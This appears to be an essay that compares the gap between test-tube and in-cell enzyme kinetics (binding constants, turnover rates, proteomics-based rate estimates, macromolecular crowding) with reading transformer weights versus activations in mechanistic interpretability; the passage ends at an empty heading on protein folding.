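# Lessons from the in vitro versus in vivo gap in molecular biology for neural network interpretability

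## What is measured in a test tube, and what is read from a network's weights?

Molecular biologists study molecules both outside and inside living cells. Work *in vitro*, Latin for "in glass", takes place outside the cell, usually on purified molecules in a dilute salt solution called a buffer. Work *in vivo*, "in the living", takes place in living cells. A test-tube experiment can measure precisely how tightly a protein binds another molecule or how fast an enzyme works. In a cell, the same protein is surrounded by thousands of other kinds of molecule, in amounts that change with the cell's circumstances, so the test-tube measurement may not predict well how the protein behaves there.

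Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, has a similar problem. Its practitioners try to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by finding the working parts inside it and tracing how they interact. They can read the strength of every connection from a file, but it is often hard to tell whether a strong connection matters on any real input. If the two problems are alike enough, biochemists' long experience of relating test-tube results to living cells might save interpretability researchers some effort.

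### Purified molecules and their constants

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, converting a starting molecule (the substrate) into a product. To study an enzyme in vitro, biochemists break cells open and separate it from everything else by size, chemical properties or binding. They often first add a short tag to the enzyme's gene, so that the protein sticks to a prepared material while the rest of the cell's contents wash past.

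*Parameter Reliability and Understanding Enzyme Function* (McDonald and Tipton, 2022) gives two reasons for purifying an enzyme before measuring its activity. Other enzymes in the mixture can interfere with the measurement, and it is generally hard to establish which reaction an enzyme catalyses until it is pure. Pyruvate carboxylase illustrates the first problem. The standard test for it adds a helper enzyme that processes the product further and in doing so uses up NADH, a molecule whose disappearance an optical instrument can follow. If the sample still contains lactate dehydrogenase, that enzyme uses up NADH too, and the instrument registers activity that did not come from pyruvate carboxylase.

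Purification can also damage the molecule being studied. Cells regulate some enzymes by attaching small chemical groups to them, and those groups may come off during purification. One standard procedure for the enzyme fructose-bisphosphatase clipped the protein slightly, which changed the acidity at which it worked best and made it less sensitive to one of its natural inhibitors. McDonald and Tipton report that some early simulations of metabolism seem to have used data from enzymes altered in this way.

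The simplest property to measure on a pure protein is binding. Call the protein P and its partner, the ligand, L, and let square brackets stand for concentration. Complexes of the two form at a rate proportional to both free concentrations, kon[L][P], and fall apart at a rate proportional to the number of complexes, koff[LP], as *Binding Affinity Determination in Drug Design* sets out. At equilibrium the two rates are equal. Rearranging gives [L][P]/[LP] = koff/kon, and this ratio is the dissociation constant, Kd. The share of the protein that has a ligand attached follows directly:

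occupancy = [L] / (Kd + [L])

Kd is the free ligand concentration, [L], at which half of the binding sites are filled. A low Kd means tight binding. Experimenters measure Kd by titration, in which they hold one partner at a constant concentration, vary the other, and fit a curve to the signal. The Kd values of fifteen antibodies and their targets listed in *Exploring antibody–antigen binding affinity using degree-based topological indices* range from 0.007 to 500 nanomolar (nM, billionths of a mole per litre).

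If a protein binds a ligand with a Kd of 10 nM, 9% of the protein is bound when the free ligand concentration is 1 nM, 50% at 10 nM, 91% at 100 nM, and 99% at 1,000 nM. The Kd is the same in each case, so someone who knows only the Kd cannot tell whether the protein in a given cell is mostly unbound or mostly bound.

The formula also requires the concentration of free ligand, not the total. Suppose a compartment holds 100 nM of the ligand in total and 200 nM of the protein. Putting 100 nM into the formula gives 91% again, which is wrong because most of the ligand is already bound to protein. Solving for the equilibrium gives about 8 nM of free ligand and an occupancy of 46%.

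An enzyme has to turn its substrate over as well as bind it, so biochemists describe it with two constants. The turnover number, kcat, is the most reactions that one enzyme molecule can carry out per second. The Michaelis constant, KM, is the substrate concentration at which the enzyme runs at half its maximal rate. With [E] for the concentration of enzyme and [S] for that of substrate,

rate = kcat[E][S] / (KM + [S])

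As [S] rises, the rate levels off at kcat[E], which biochemists call Vmax. The formula describes the initial rate, before the substrate runs low or the product builds up enough to slow the reaction.

For realistic numbers there is a survey of several thousand enzymes by Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues (2011), in *The moderately efficient enzyme*. Their "average enzyme" has a kcat of about 10 per second and a ratio kcat/KM of about 100,000 per molar per second, far below the star performers that fill textbooks. An enzyme with exactly those two values has a KM of 0.1 millimolar (mM). Here is how fast it makes product, in micromolar (µM) per second, at two enzyme concentrations and three substrate concentrations:

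| Substrate | With 0.1 µM enzyme | With 1 µM enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 mM | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 mM | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 mM | 0.9 | 9.1 |

The slowest and fastest entries differ a hundredfold, even though kcat and KM are the same in both. A biochemist who has looked up these constants still can't predict the reaction rate in a cell without knowing how much enzyme and substrate it contains at that moment. McDonald and Tipton likewise complain that kcat is of little help when nobody knows how much of the enzyme the cell contains.

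They also object to the word "constant", because KM and Vmax depend on temperature, acidity and salt concentration, and so are parameters of an enzyme under stated conditions. Experimenters often choose those conditions for convenience. Many studies of alcohol dehydrogenase, for instance, used alkaline solutions because these suited the direction of reaction under study, regardless of the tissue's acidity. Most kinetic studies also leave out macromolecular crowding, the effect on a reaction of the large molecules that fill much of a cell's volume.

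Most enzymes also act on two or more substrates at once, so the constants for one substrate depend on the concentration of the other. McDonald and Tipton describe a case in which the effective turnover number is kcat/(1 + KM,B/[B]), where [B] is the concentration of the second substrate, B, and KM,B is its Michaelis constant. If [B] equals KM,B, an enzyme with a true kcat of 10 per second behaves as if its kcat were 5. Biochemists call such a value an apparent constant, meaning the value a constant seems to have when the effects of a particular setting are included.

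### Weights, activations and features

Most interpretability researchers study transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers processes these vectors, and the network then scores every token that might come next.

A neural network computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights set how strongly one part of the network acts on another, and once training has fixed them, they are the same for every text. Activations are the values the network computes while it processes a particular text, so they change from text to text. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the weights as implementing an algorithm that transforms the activations, step by step,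 into an output.

Transformers are tractable because of how their layers connect. Each layer takes its input from a shared vector, one per token, and adds its result back to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and is just the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

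Layers alternate between two types. An attention layer moves information between tokens using units called heads. Each head computes a "query" and a "key" vector from every token, then compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones. The better the match, the more weight that token gets. The head then blends "values", a third set of vectors computed from the tokens, in proportion to those weights and copies the result to the current token. Elhage and colleagues showed that the two operations separate cleanly, with the query and key matrices determining where information comes from and the value and output matrices determining what moves. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer model that had to complete the acronym of a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. They traced paths from "Digital",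 "Analytics" and "Group" through attention heads to the position where the model produced "DAG".

The other type of layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Many neurons stand for more than one thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they ruled out a subtle property shared by all three. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. A feature here is a direction in the activations that researchers take to stand for one property of the input,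 and it typically spans many neurons.

A transcoder is one way to separate the features. It replaces an MLP layer with a much wider but sparse one, meaning that only a few of its units are active on any one token. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders with a penalty for differing from the real layer's output and another for the total activity of the units. Each unit is a candidate feature with two vectors. The encoder vector determines how active the feature is, given the current residual stream. The decoder vector, scaled by that activity, is what the feature adds to the stream.

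Because every layer adds to the same stream, a feature in an early layer can act directly on a feature in a much later one. Elhage and colleagues call the strength of such a link a virtual weight, and obtain it by multiplying the output matrix of the first component by the input matrix of the second. For two transcoder features the calculation shrinks to a dot product: multiply the early feature's decoder vector by the later feature's encoder vector, entry by entry, and add up the results. On a given token, the early feature then contributes to the later one

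attribution = source activation × (decoder vector · encoder vector)

Dunefsky and colleagues label the first factor input-dependent and the second input-invariant. For example, if the decoder vector is (2, 0, 1) and the encoder vector is (0.5, 3, −0.4), their dot product is 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6. It depends only on the weights, so it stays 0.6 whatever text the network processes. If the source feature has an activation of 5, it contributes 5 × 0.6 = 3 to the later feature. If its activation is zero, it contributes nothing. A contribution of 3 does not guarantee that the later feature becomes active, because that feature's activation depends on the sum of everything that reaches it. If other features contribute −4 in total, the sum is −1 (ignoring any constant offset) and the ReLU returns zero.

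Dunefsky and colleagues use an example about surnames to explain why a researcher would look for the fixed factor instead of just running the network and watching. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. The experiment leaves open whether English surnames would do the same, and whether the Polish feature might be active on other sentences with no effect. A quantity that holds for all inputs would help answer both questions. In a small demonstration of what the weights alone can reveal, they took one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model, and scored every token in the vocabulary against its encoder vector. The top five were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Without looking at any sentences, they concluded that the feature responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

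Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call weights the most natural starting point for a description of a network that holds in every context. But they add that superposition produces interference weights, which are virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

The second factor in the formula is fixed only when one feature acts on another directly, at the same token. When the effect passes through an attention head, its size also depends on how strongly one token attends to another, which changes with the text. Ameisen and colleagues therefore freeze the attention pattern, along with a rescaling step called normalisation, at the values that a particular prompt produces. The link between two features is then a single number again, but it is specific to that prompt. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia,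 Jain and colleagues (2025) use the frozen version for the same reason, and warn that analysing weights alone can mislead for features that depend on context.

### The fixed factor and the changing one

The two sets of formulas correspond fairly well. The pairing below is an inference from their form, since Dunefsky and colleagues derived theirs for networks without considering enzymes.

| | Biochemistry | Transformer with transcoders |
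|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Kd, kcat, KM | virtual weight between two features |
| Depends on the setting | concentrations | activation of the source feature |
| Result | occupancy, reaction rate | contribution to the later feature |

A constant or a weight does not depend on context, at least under the conditions that McDonald and Tipton insist on stating. Context does affect what actually happens, which is the flux (the rate at which material passes through a reaction) in the cell and the activation of the later feature in the network. A large virtual weight has no effect if the feature it comes from is never active, just as an efficient enzyme has no effect in a cell that does not make it.

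The enzyme formula is closest to the attribution formula when [S] is far below KM. It then reduces to (kcat/KM)[E][S], which, like the attribution formula, is a constant multiplied by quantities that vary. For the average enzyme above, at 1 µM and with 0.01 mM of substrate, this approximation gives 1 µM per second, while the full formula gives 0.9. At higher substrate concentrations the resemblance weakens, because the enzyme saturates while the attribution keeps rising in proportion to the source. The network's nonlinearity comes instead at the later feature, after all the contributions have been added.

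One difference is measurement error. A network's weights are numbers in a file, and everyone who opens the file finds the same ones. A KM comes from fitting a curve to noisy rates, and its reported error can understate the uncertainty. McDonald and Tipton point out that this error often reflects only the scatter around a single fitted curve, or the small inaccuracies of an automatic pipette, when a reader would expect it to reflect the spread between independent experiments. The advantage of weights is a little smaller than it looks, though. A virtual weight between two transcoder features is calculated exactly, but it depends on the transcoders as well as on the network, and transcoders are themselves trained approximations.

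The two fields also differ in how much researchers can observe. Biochemists can estimate the activity of only a few enzymes inside living cells, mainly those whose substrates pass easily through the cell's outer membrane. For the rest, they have to use broken cells. According to McDonald and Tipton, hopes of inferring the amount of each protein from the cell's messenger RNA (the working copies of its genes) have not been realized, and even a correct amount need not correspond to the enzyme's activity. In a neural network, researchers can easily observe every activation, weight and gradient (how much a small change in one number would alter another), but Voss, Cammarata and colleagues write in *Visualizing Weights* (2021) that the hard part is working out what the values represent.

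When test-tube constants predict the wrong rate for a cell, a biochemist can always suspect a concentration that nobody measured. An interpretability researcher can't explain a failed prediction this way, because the missing quantities can be measured for any text they run through the network. If a large weight doesn't matter, the reason must be how the network combines its parts or how the researcher divided it into parts.

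### Earlier comparisons with biology

Interpretability researchers have been borrowing ideas from biology for some time, mostly about cells and microscopes. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, opens with the microscope, which let biologists see cells and so created a new field. The paper uses this comparison to argue for spending thousands of hours on individual neurons and the connections between them, instead of looking for one simple explanation of the whole network. It also follows the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three bold claims about cells in 1839. Two of them survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues likewise offered three speculative claims: features are the basic units of networks, weights connect features into meaningful circuits, and similar features and circuits appear in different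 models.

Voss and colleagues compared the study of artificial networks with neuroscience, where a map of a brain's wiring shows which neurons connect to which, but not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. Researchers who study artificial networks can read all of this directly from the weights, and Voss and colleagues found it odd that so few did.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compare training with evolution, since both are simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms, and suggest that features might be to a model what cells are to an organism. The comparison supports a descriptive kind of science, in which they examine particular behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku case by case and test each proposed mechanism by intervening in the model. They caution that biologists know what a cell is, whereas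 the notion of a feature is still fuzzy and changes as the tools improve.

In a later overview of this line of work, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath use biology to argue for patience with partial theories. Biologists describe life at several levels, from molecules to ecosystems, each useful for something, and the three expect interpretability to need a similar mix of descriptions. Elsewhere in the overview, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen acknowledge the limits of tracing attributions one prompt at a time. A trace can show how a model works out 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds any two numbers.

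## How well do test-tube enzyme rates predict rates in cells?

An enzyme's kcat, the maximum rate per molecule measured in a test tube, should be an upper limit on its rate in a cell, where scarce substrate may slow it down. Biologists can now check this for hundreds of enzymes at a time because they can count thousands of different proteins in one sample of cells. In the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the test-tube and cell rates typically differ by a factor of three or four. In yeast they agree much less well, partly because of how biochemists had prepared the enzymes.

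### Dividing flux by the amount of enzyme

To estimate how fast an enzyme works in a living cell, researchers divide the flux through its reaction by the amount of enzyme present. If a cell makes 5 µM of product per second using 1 µM of enzyme, each enzyme molecule carries out five reactions per second on average. This average is the apparent catalytic rate, kapp. Davidi and Milo (2017) review the method in *Lessons on enzyme kinetics from quantitative proteomics*.

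Researchers measure the amount of enzyme by mass spectrometry. They cut the cell's proteins into fragments, weigh the fragments, and use the strength of the signals to work out how much of each protein the sample contained. Flux is harder to measure, so they often calculate it. In flux balance analysis, they start from a list of the organism's known reactions and assume the cell makes every intermediate as fast as it uses it up. They also fix the growth rate and nutrient uptake at experimental values. Many combinations of fluxes usually still fit, so researchers often choose the one with the smallest total flux. Alternatively, they can feed the cells a nutrient that contains carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon, and infer the fluxes from where the heavy atoms end up.

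A single kapp is a poor guide to kcat. Xu, Razaghi-Moghadam and Nikoloski (2021), in *Maximization of non-idle enzymes improves the coverage*, write the relationship as

kapp = kcat × η

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on conditions in the cell. A shortage of substrate lowers η, because enzyme molecules then spend part of their time waiting, as *The protein cost of metabolic fluxes* (2016) explains. For the "average enzyme" of Bar-Even and colleagues, kapp rises from 0.9 per second at 0.01 mM of substrate to 9.1 at 1 mM.

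Back-reaction also lowers η. Many reactions run in both directions, and the flux estimate is only the difference between the forward and reverse rates. If each enzyme molecule converts six substrate molecules into product every second and converts four product molecules back, its kapp is only 2 per second.

Both effects can make kapp smaller than kcat but never larger. Researchers therefore repeat the calculation for many growth conditions and keep the highest value. For the average enzyme, over that range of substrate concentrations, they would get 9.1, close to the true 10. If the substrate never rose above 0.1 mM in any of those conditions, they would get 5 and couldn't tell from the data that it was too low. So Xu and colleagues treat the maximum as a lower bound on kcat.

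The method requires each reaction to belong to one known enzyme, and each enzyme to one reaction, because otherwise researchers can't tell which protein to divide by. They mostly leave out reactions that several enzymes share and enzymes built from more than one kind of protein. Mass spectrometry usually does not distinguish active from inactive copies of an enzyme, so inactive copies lower the result. Taking the maximum also favours overestimates. If one measurement puts the amount of enzyme at half its true value, kapp doubles for that condition and may well become the maximum.

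### Results for *E. coli* and yeast

In *Global characterization of in vivo enzyme catalytic rates*, Davidi and colleagues (2016) applied the method to *E. coli*, using data from 31 growth conditions. Published test-tube values exist for only about 130 of the bacterium's enzymes, so any comparison can cover only a small part of its metabolism. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the maximum in-cell rate and kcat was r² = 0.62, meaning that one statistically accounts for 62% of the variation in the other. The root-mean-square difference, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors, was 0.54 log units, so the two rates typically differed about 3.5-fold (10^0.54 ≈ 3.5). Davidi and colleagues concluded that the two rates "generally concur".

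Other groups have found similar results. Xu and colleagues reran the analysis with 139 test-tube values and got a correlation of r = 0.74 (r² of about 0.55). Heckmann, Campeau and colleagues (2020), in *Kinetic profiling of metabolic specialists demonstrates stability and consistency*, varied the bacteria's genes instead of their food. They used 21 strains, most of which lacked a gene for central metabolism and had evolved in the laboratory until they grew fast again. For the 125 enzymes with a test-tube value, R² was 0.59.

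The agreement was much weaker in yeast. Chen and Nielsen (2021), in *In vitro turnover numbers do not reflect in vivo activities of yeast enzymes*, estimated rates in cells for 358 reactions under 26 conditions. The R² between these estimates and test-tube kcat values was only 0.28.

Chen and Nielsen then compared enzymes by the organism they had been purified from. To get large amounts of a protein, biochemists often insert its gene into another organism, usually *E. coli*, and purify the protein from that. For yeast enzymes made in a foreign host, they found no correlation between kcat and the rate in yeast, but R² rose to 0.41 for enzymes purified from yeast itself. They suspect that *E. coli* fails to attach the small chemical groups with which yeast regulates its enzymes, and note that 27 of the 29 reactions in the foreign-host group involve enzymes with reported modifications of this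 kind. That is suggestive, but a matching count for the other group would make it stronger evidence, since such modifications are common in yeast.

Chen and Nielsen also checked whether errors in their in-cell rates could explain the weak correlations. The flux calculation allowed more than one solution, but fewer than 8% of the maximum rates could be off by more than tenfold for this reason, and removing them barely changed the correlations. Using each enzyme's second-highest rate, to limit the effect of a single faulty protein measurement, did not help either (R² was 0.25 overall and 0.39 for enzymes from yeast). These checks would not catch an error in the list of reactions, because every flux calculation used the same list.

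Even the 0.41 is below the figure for *E. coli*, possibly because enzyme rates vary more between conditions in yeast. When Chen and Nielsen correlated in-cell rates between pairs of conditions, the lowest R² was around 0.4, whereas earlier work on *E. coli* found none below 0.9. The more the rates vary, the more the maximum rate depends on which conditions the researchers included.

### What a correlation on a logarithmic scale hides

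Measured kcat values span more than six orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to compare them on a log scale. But errors that look small on that scale can have a large effect on a cell.

Suppose biochemists measure a kcat of 10 per second for an enzyme whose maximum rate in the cell is 3.5 times lower, about 2.9 per second. The cell needs a flux of 10 µM per second through the reaction. From the test-tube value, they would predict that 1 µM of enzyme is enough, but the cell needs 3.5 µM. In a volume of one cubic micrometre, roughly that of a bacterium, those concentrations correspond to about 600 and 2,100 molecules. On a logarithmic plot spanning six orders of magnitude, however, the enzyme lies only 0.54 units from the line of perfect agreement, less than a tenth of the length of the axis.

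If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, test-tube and cell rates differ by more than 3.5-fold for about a third of enzymes and by more than twelvefold for about one in twenty. Test-tube values are still much more accurate than values picked at random. Davidi and Milo calculate that picking a kcat at random from the known *E. coli* values, as modellers often do for unmeasured enzymes, gives an average error of more than tenfold.

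A correlation also doesn't measure any shift that affects all enzymes equally. If every enzyme worked exactly ten times more slowly in the cell than in the test tube, r² would still be 1. The gap was even larger in the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas*, where in-cell rates were typically about 25 times lower than the kcat values, according to *Proteomics and constraint-based modelling reveal enzyme kinetic properties of Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*.

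r² also depends on how widely the kcat values are spread. If in-cell rates scatter around kcat by 0.54 log units in two organisms, but the logarithms of the kcat values have a standard deviation of 0.7 in one and 0.35 in the other, r² is 0.63 in the first and 0.30 in the second. The lower r² for yeast therefore does not by itself prove that test-tube values are further off there. Some certainly are far off, though, since Chen and Nielsen's plots show enzymes whose test-tube and in-cell rates differ by more than a hundredfold.

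All these figures use an enzyme's highest rate across many conditions. A biologist usually wants its rate in one particular condition, which is harder to predict. Davidi and Milo compared enzymes' actual rates with their maximum in-cell rates in *E. coli* growing on the sugars glucose or galactose. About 30% of the enzyme mass was running at less than a tenth of its maximum rate, although some of these enzymes may have had other functions that the flux calculation missed. When Chen and Nielsen compared kcat with in-cell rates in yeast separately for each condition, most of the correlations were poor.

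### Causes other than crowding

Macromolecular crowding is an obvious possible cause of a gap this large, but many other factors could also produce one. Some change the rate in the cell, while others make the test-tube value wrong for the enzyme as it exists there. The sorting in this table is inferred from how each cause works.

| Possible cause | What it changes | Have these studies separated it? |
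|---|---|---|
| Too little substrate | Lowers the in-cell rate | Partly, by Davidi and colleagues |
| Back-reaction | Lowers the in-cell rate | Partly, by Davidi and colleagues |
| Missing modifications | Raises or lowers the test-tube kcat | Only indirectly, through Chen and Nielsen's split by host |
| Missing partners or regulators | Raises or lowers the test-tube kcat | No |
| Wrong acidity, salts or temperature | Raises or lowers the test-tube kcat | No |
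| Inconsistent assays | Raises or lowers the test-tube kcat | No |

In *E. coli*, Davidi and colleagues found that test-tube and cellular enzyme rates agreed more closely after they accounted for substrate shortage and the reverse reaction. Substrate shortage probably cannot explain the largest gaps, because Davidi and Milo estimate that it very rarely changes an enzyme's rate by more than tenfold.

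Substrate supply can markedly affect enzyme rates in cells that are short of food. Mekki, Faquir and colleagues (2026), in *In Vivo Enzyme Catalytic Rates in Formate‐Growing Methanococcus maripaludis*, analysed data on a methane-producing microbe whose growth depended on how fast experimenters supplied its only food, formate. It was grown at four rates, from 0.003 to 0.087 per hour. At each higher rate, the enzymes worked closer to their kcat, while the cells' protein composition stayed largely the same. Since much the same enzymes were handling more material, a better supply of substrate probably explains the change.

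Other causes come from how biochemists run their assays. Many enzymes respond to regulators, molecules that bind away from the site of the reaction and speed it up or slow it down. Davidi and Milo explain that experimenters often leave regulators out because nobody has identified them or their concentration in the cell is unclear. Leaving out a protein that binds to the enzyme can even change which reaction takes place. McDonald and Tipton give the example of an enzyme that makes N-acetyllactosamine on its own but makes lactose, the sugar in milk, when bound to the protein α-lactalbumin. Chemical modifications to enzymes are just as hard to reproduce in a test tube, since cells alter them as conditions change. In yeast, about 20% of the enzymes of central metabolism gain or lose phosphate groups between growth conditions.

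Measured rates also depend on the assay conditions, which vary between studies. McDonald and Tipton cite studies of two closely related rat enzymes, hexokinase from muscle at pH 6.0 and glucokinase from liver at pH 8.0, a hundredfold difference in hydrogen ion concentration. Most experimenters work at 30 °C, but some older studies used 25 °C or just "room temperature". Phosphate and potassium ions activate some enzymes and inhibit others. Two popular buffers, Tris and HEPES, inhibit one of the enzymes that make carbamoyl phosphate.

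Laboratories can also differ in how they calculate an enzyme's rate. Some enzymes consist of four identical subunits, each with its own active site. If one laboratory reports reactions per whole enzyme and another reports reactions per subunit, their numbers differ fourfold. That difference is larger than the typical error in *E. coli*, though it comes only from the choice of unit.

### How much of the gap comes from the test-tube values?

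Heckmann and colleagues suspect that mixed assay methods are an important reason test-tube rates differ from rates in cells. Their in-cell rates correlated with those of Davidi and colleagues with an R² of 0.9, even though Heckmann's group altered genes and used carbon-13 to estimate fluxes, while Davidi's group varied growth conditions and calculated the fluxes. Each set correlated with the test-tube values with an R² of only 0.59. The test-tube values come from hundreds of publications with different protocols, and databases often list quite different values for the same enzyme.

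This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Anything that changes an enzyme's rate in the same way in all *E. coli* cells, such as a regulator that is always present, would also make two in-cell datasets agree with each other and disagree with test-tube rates. In-cell rates also have errors. For the enzyme FAD reductase, Davidi and colleagues calculated a flux 1,000 times higher than the one Heckmann and colleagues got from carbon-13 data, although the two groups found similar amounts of the protein.

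Enzymes that seem to work faster in cells than in test tubes provide more direct evidence. Substrate shortage and back-reaction cannot explain this difference, because both lower the rate in cells. *An empirical model of aminoacylation kinetics* considers the 20 *E. coli* enzymes that attach amino acids to transfer RNA, the molecule that carries them to where the cell builds proteins. For six of these enzymes, even the highest measured kcat is lower than the rate the cell needs. Unless the estimates of the cell's needs or enzyme levels are wrong, the assays lacked something that makes these enzymes faster in cells. Mekki and colleagues suspect that assays also underestimated enzyme rates in their microbe. Several of its methane-making enzymes quickly lose activity when exposed to traces of oxygen, so biochemists may have measured partly inactivated samples.

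Some of the worst agreement in the literature comes from studies that used kcat values not measured on the enzymes in question. Mekki and colleagues found almost no correlation across 99 enzymes (R² = 0.014), but their kcat values were predictions from a machine-learning model trained on test-tube data from other enzymes. In *Chlamydomonas*, the rank correlation was 0.19 across 405 reactions, but the kcat values came from the closest species with a published figure, and many reactions shared the same value. Both results show the risk of using predicted kcat values or ones borrowed from other organisms, but they are weak evidence about how well careful measurements on the right enzymes would predict rates in cells.

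Studies also differ in which published value they use when there are several. For *E. coli*, Davidi and colleagues took the highest in BRENDA, a large database of enzyme measurements. *Current State, Challenges, and Opportunities in Genome-Scale Resource Allocation Models* lists an R² of 0.45 for the plant *Arabidopsis*, based on the median value. Using the highest value makes sense if most faults in an assay reduce an enzyme's activity, but the median could give a different correlation from the same data. Differences in R² between organisms therefore reflect the choice of value as well as biology.

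A badly trained transcoder, which would distort the virtual weights between its features and others, is the nearest thing in interpretability to a badly prepared enzyme. Chen and Nielsen were writing only about enzymes, but researchers could adapt their split by host. If large virtual weights fail to predict what happens on real text, researchers could group them by the transcoder they came from and see whether the failures cluster. If they do, the transcoder would be a better place to look for the fault than the network.

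## What does the crowded interior of a cell do to binding and catalysis?

The fluid inside a cell contains roughly 200 to 400 grams of proteins, nucleic acids and other large molecules per litre, according to Vöpel and Makhatadze (2012), in *Enzyme Activity in the Crowded Milieu*. Their test-tube assay of one small enzyme, acylphosphatase, contained about 0.0001 grams of it per litre. Despite this more than millionfold difference, some constants measured in test tubes barely change in cells, while others change by a factor of about sixty. The main theory of crowding often predicts the wrong direction of change.

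### Excluded volume

The oldest explanation of crowding starts from the fact that two molecules cannot be in the same place. Large molecules fill up to 40% of the cell fluid's volume, according to *Varying molecular interactions explain aspects of crowder-dependent enzyme function* (Ostrowska, Feig and Trylska, 2023). Most of the remaining space consists of gaps too small for another protein.

Crowding should favour binding because two proteins exclude the surrounding molecules (the crowders) from less space when bound than when apart. If the proteins and crowders are modelled as spheres of equal size, the centre of a crowder cannot come closer than two radii to the centre of a protein, so each protein keeps crowder centres out of a region eight times its own volume. Two separate proteins exclude 16 protein volumes. When they bind and touch, their excluded regions overlap by 2.5 volumes,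 and the total falls to 13.5. This gives the crowders more possible arrangements, which makes the bound state more probable. *Macromolecular Crowding, Phase Separation, and Homeostasis* describes the same effect in terms of energy. A molecule entering a crowded solution needs a cavity, and forming one cavity for the complex takes less energy than forming two for its parts. By the same reasoning, crowding should stabilise folded proteins, because they are more compact than unfolded ones.

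For two molecules A and B that form a complex AB, Hoppe and Minton (2019), in *Non-specific Interactions Between Macromolecular Solutes in Concentrated Solution*, give the correction

K_app = K × γA γB / γAB

K is the association constant in dilute solution (1/Kd), and K_app is the apparent constant in the crowded solution. Each γ is an activity coefficient, a measure of how a molecule interacts with everything around it. If moving the molecule from a dilute solution to the crowded one changes its free energy by ΔG, its activity coefficient is e^(ΔG/RT), where RT is the gas constant times the temperature (0.62 kcal/mol at 37 °C). In a very dilute solution every γ is 1, and K_app equals K. Repulsion from the surroundings raises γ above 1, and attraction lowers it.

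Suppose moving from a dilute solution to a crowded one raises the free energy of molecules A and B by 2 kcal/mol each and that of their complex by 3 kcal/mol. Crowding then stabilises the complex by 1 kcal/mol relative to its separate parts. With RT at 0.62 kcal/mol (37 °C), binding becomes e^(1/0.62), or about five, times stronger, so a Kd of 10 nM falls to 2 nM. At a free ligand concentration of 10 nM, occupancy rises from 50% to 83%.

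Physicists can calculate activity coefficients for hard spheres, which interact only by repelling each other on contact. The table below uses the formula in *The Effect of Attractive Interactions and Macromolecular Crowding on Crystallins Association*. It assumes that two equal spheres merge into one with their combined volume, and that the crowders are the same size as the original two.

| Volume occupied | γ of each partner | γ of the complex | K_app / K |
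|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 12 | 44 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 144 | 2,350 | 8.8 |
| 40% | 12,100 | 3.8 million | 38 |

The coefficients become enormous, but they largely cancel, so the final factor is modest until the solution is very full. The factor would be even smaller for spheres that only touch, because they are less compact than a merged sphere. On this theory, binding in a cell should be a few times to a few tens of times stronger than in a test tube.

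### Weak attractions between surfaces

Real proteins are not hard spheres. They have charged groups and oily patches, which attract or repel those of their neighbours over short distances. Hoppe and Minton call volume exclusion a "hard" interaction and these weaker ones "soft". They split the activity coefficient accordingly:

ln γ = ln γ_hard + ln γ_soft

The hard term is always positive, while the soft term is negative if attraction dominates. Early researchers had some reason to ignore the soft term, because haemoglobin, the first protein they studied carefully at high concentration, behaved much like a collection of hard spheres. Later work on other proteins showed that haemoglobin was a special case.

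A very weak attraction between molecules is enough to cancel the effect of excluded volume. In the simplest model that Hoppe and Minton use, molecules attract each other with a constant energy out to a certain distance. If that distance is a quarter of a molecule's diameter beyond contact, an attraction of about 0.44 kcal/mol at 37 °C offsets the hard repulsion between a pair of equal spheres.

The surroundings shift a binding or folding equilibrium only if they affect its two states differently. If they attract A, B and AB but leave γA γB / γAB unchanged, the binding equilibrium doesn't move. An unfolded protein exposes charged and oily groups that the folded form packs away or holds in fixed positions, so it can often stick to its neighbours in more ways. Attraction then favours unfolding, the opposite of the effect of excluded volume.

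*Molecular Crowding*, a history of the field, identifies an experiment by Miklos and colleagues on a small protein, chymotrypsin inhibitor 2, as a turning point. A synthetic polymer stabilised the protein, but two protein crowders, bovine serum albumin and lysozyme, destabilised it, as Vöpel and Makhatadze note. Synthetic polymers also differ in their effects. *Beyond the Excluded Volume Effects* reports that human α-lactalbumin without its calcium begins to lose its structure at about 40 °C in dilute solution. Dextran raised the protein's melting temperature by 12.6 °C and Ficoll by 3.8 °C, but two sizes of polyethylene glycol lowered it by 6 and 4 °C. Biochemists have used all three polymers as supposedly inert stand-ins for the contents of a cell.

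### Protein folding in living cells

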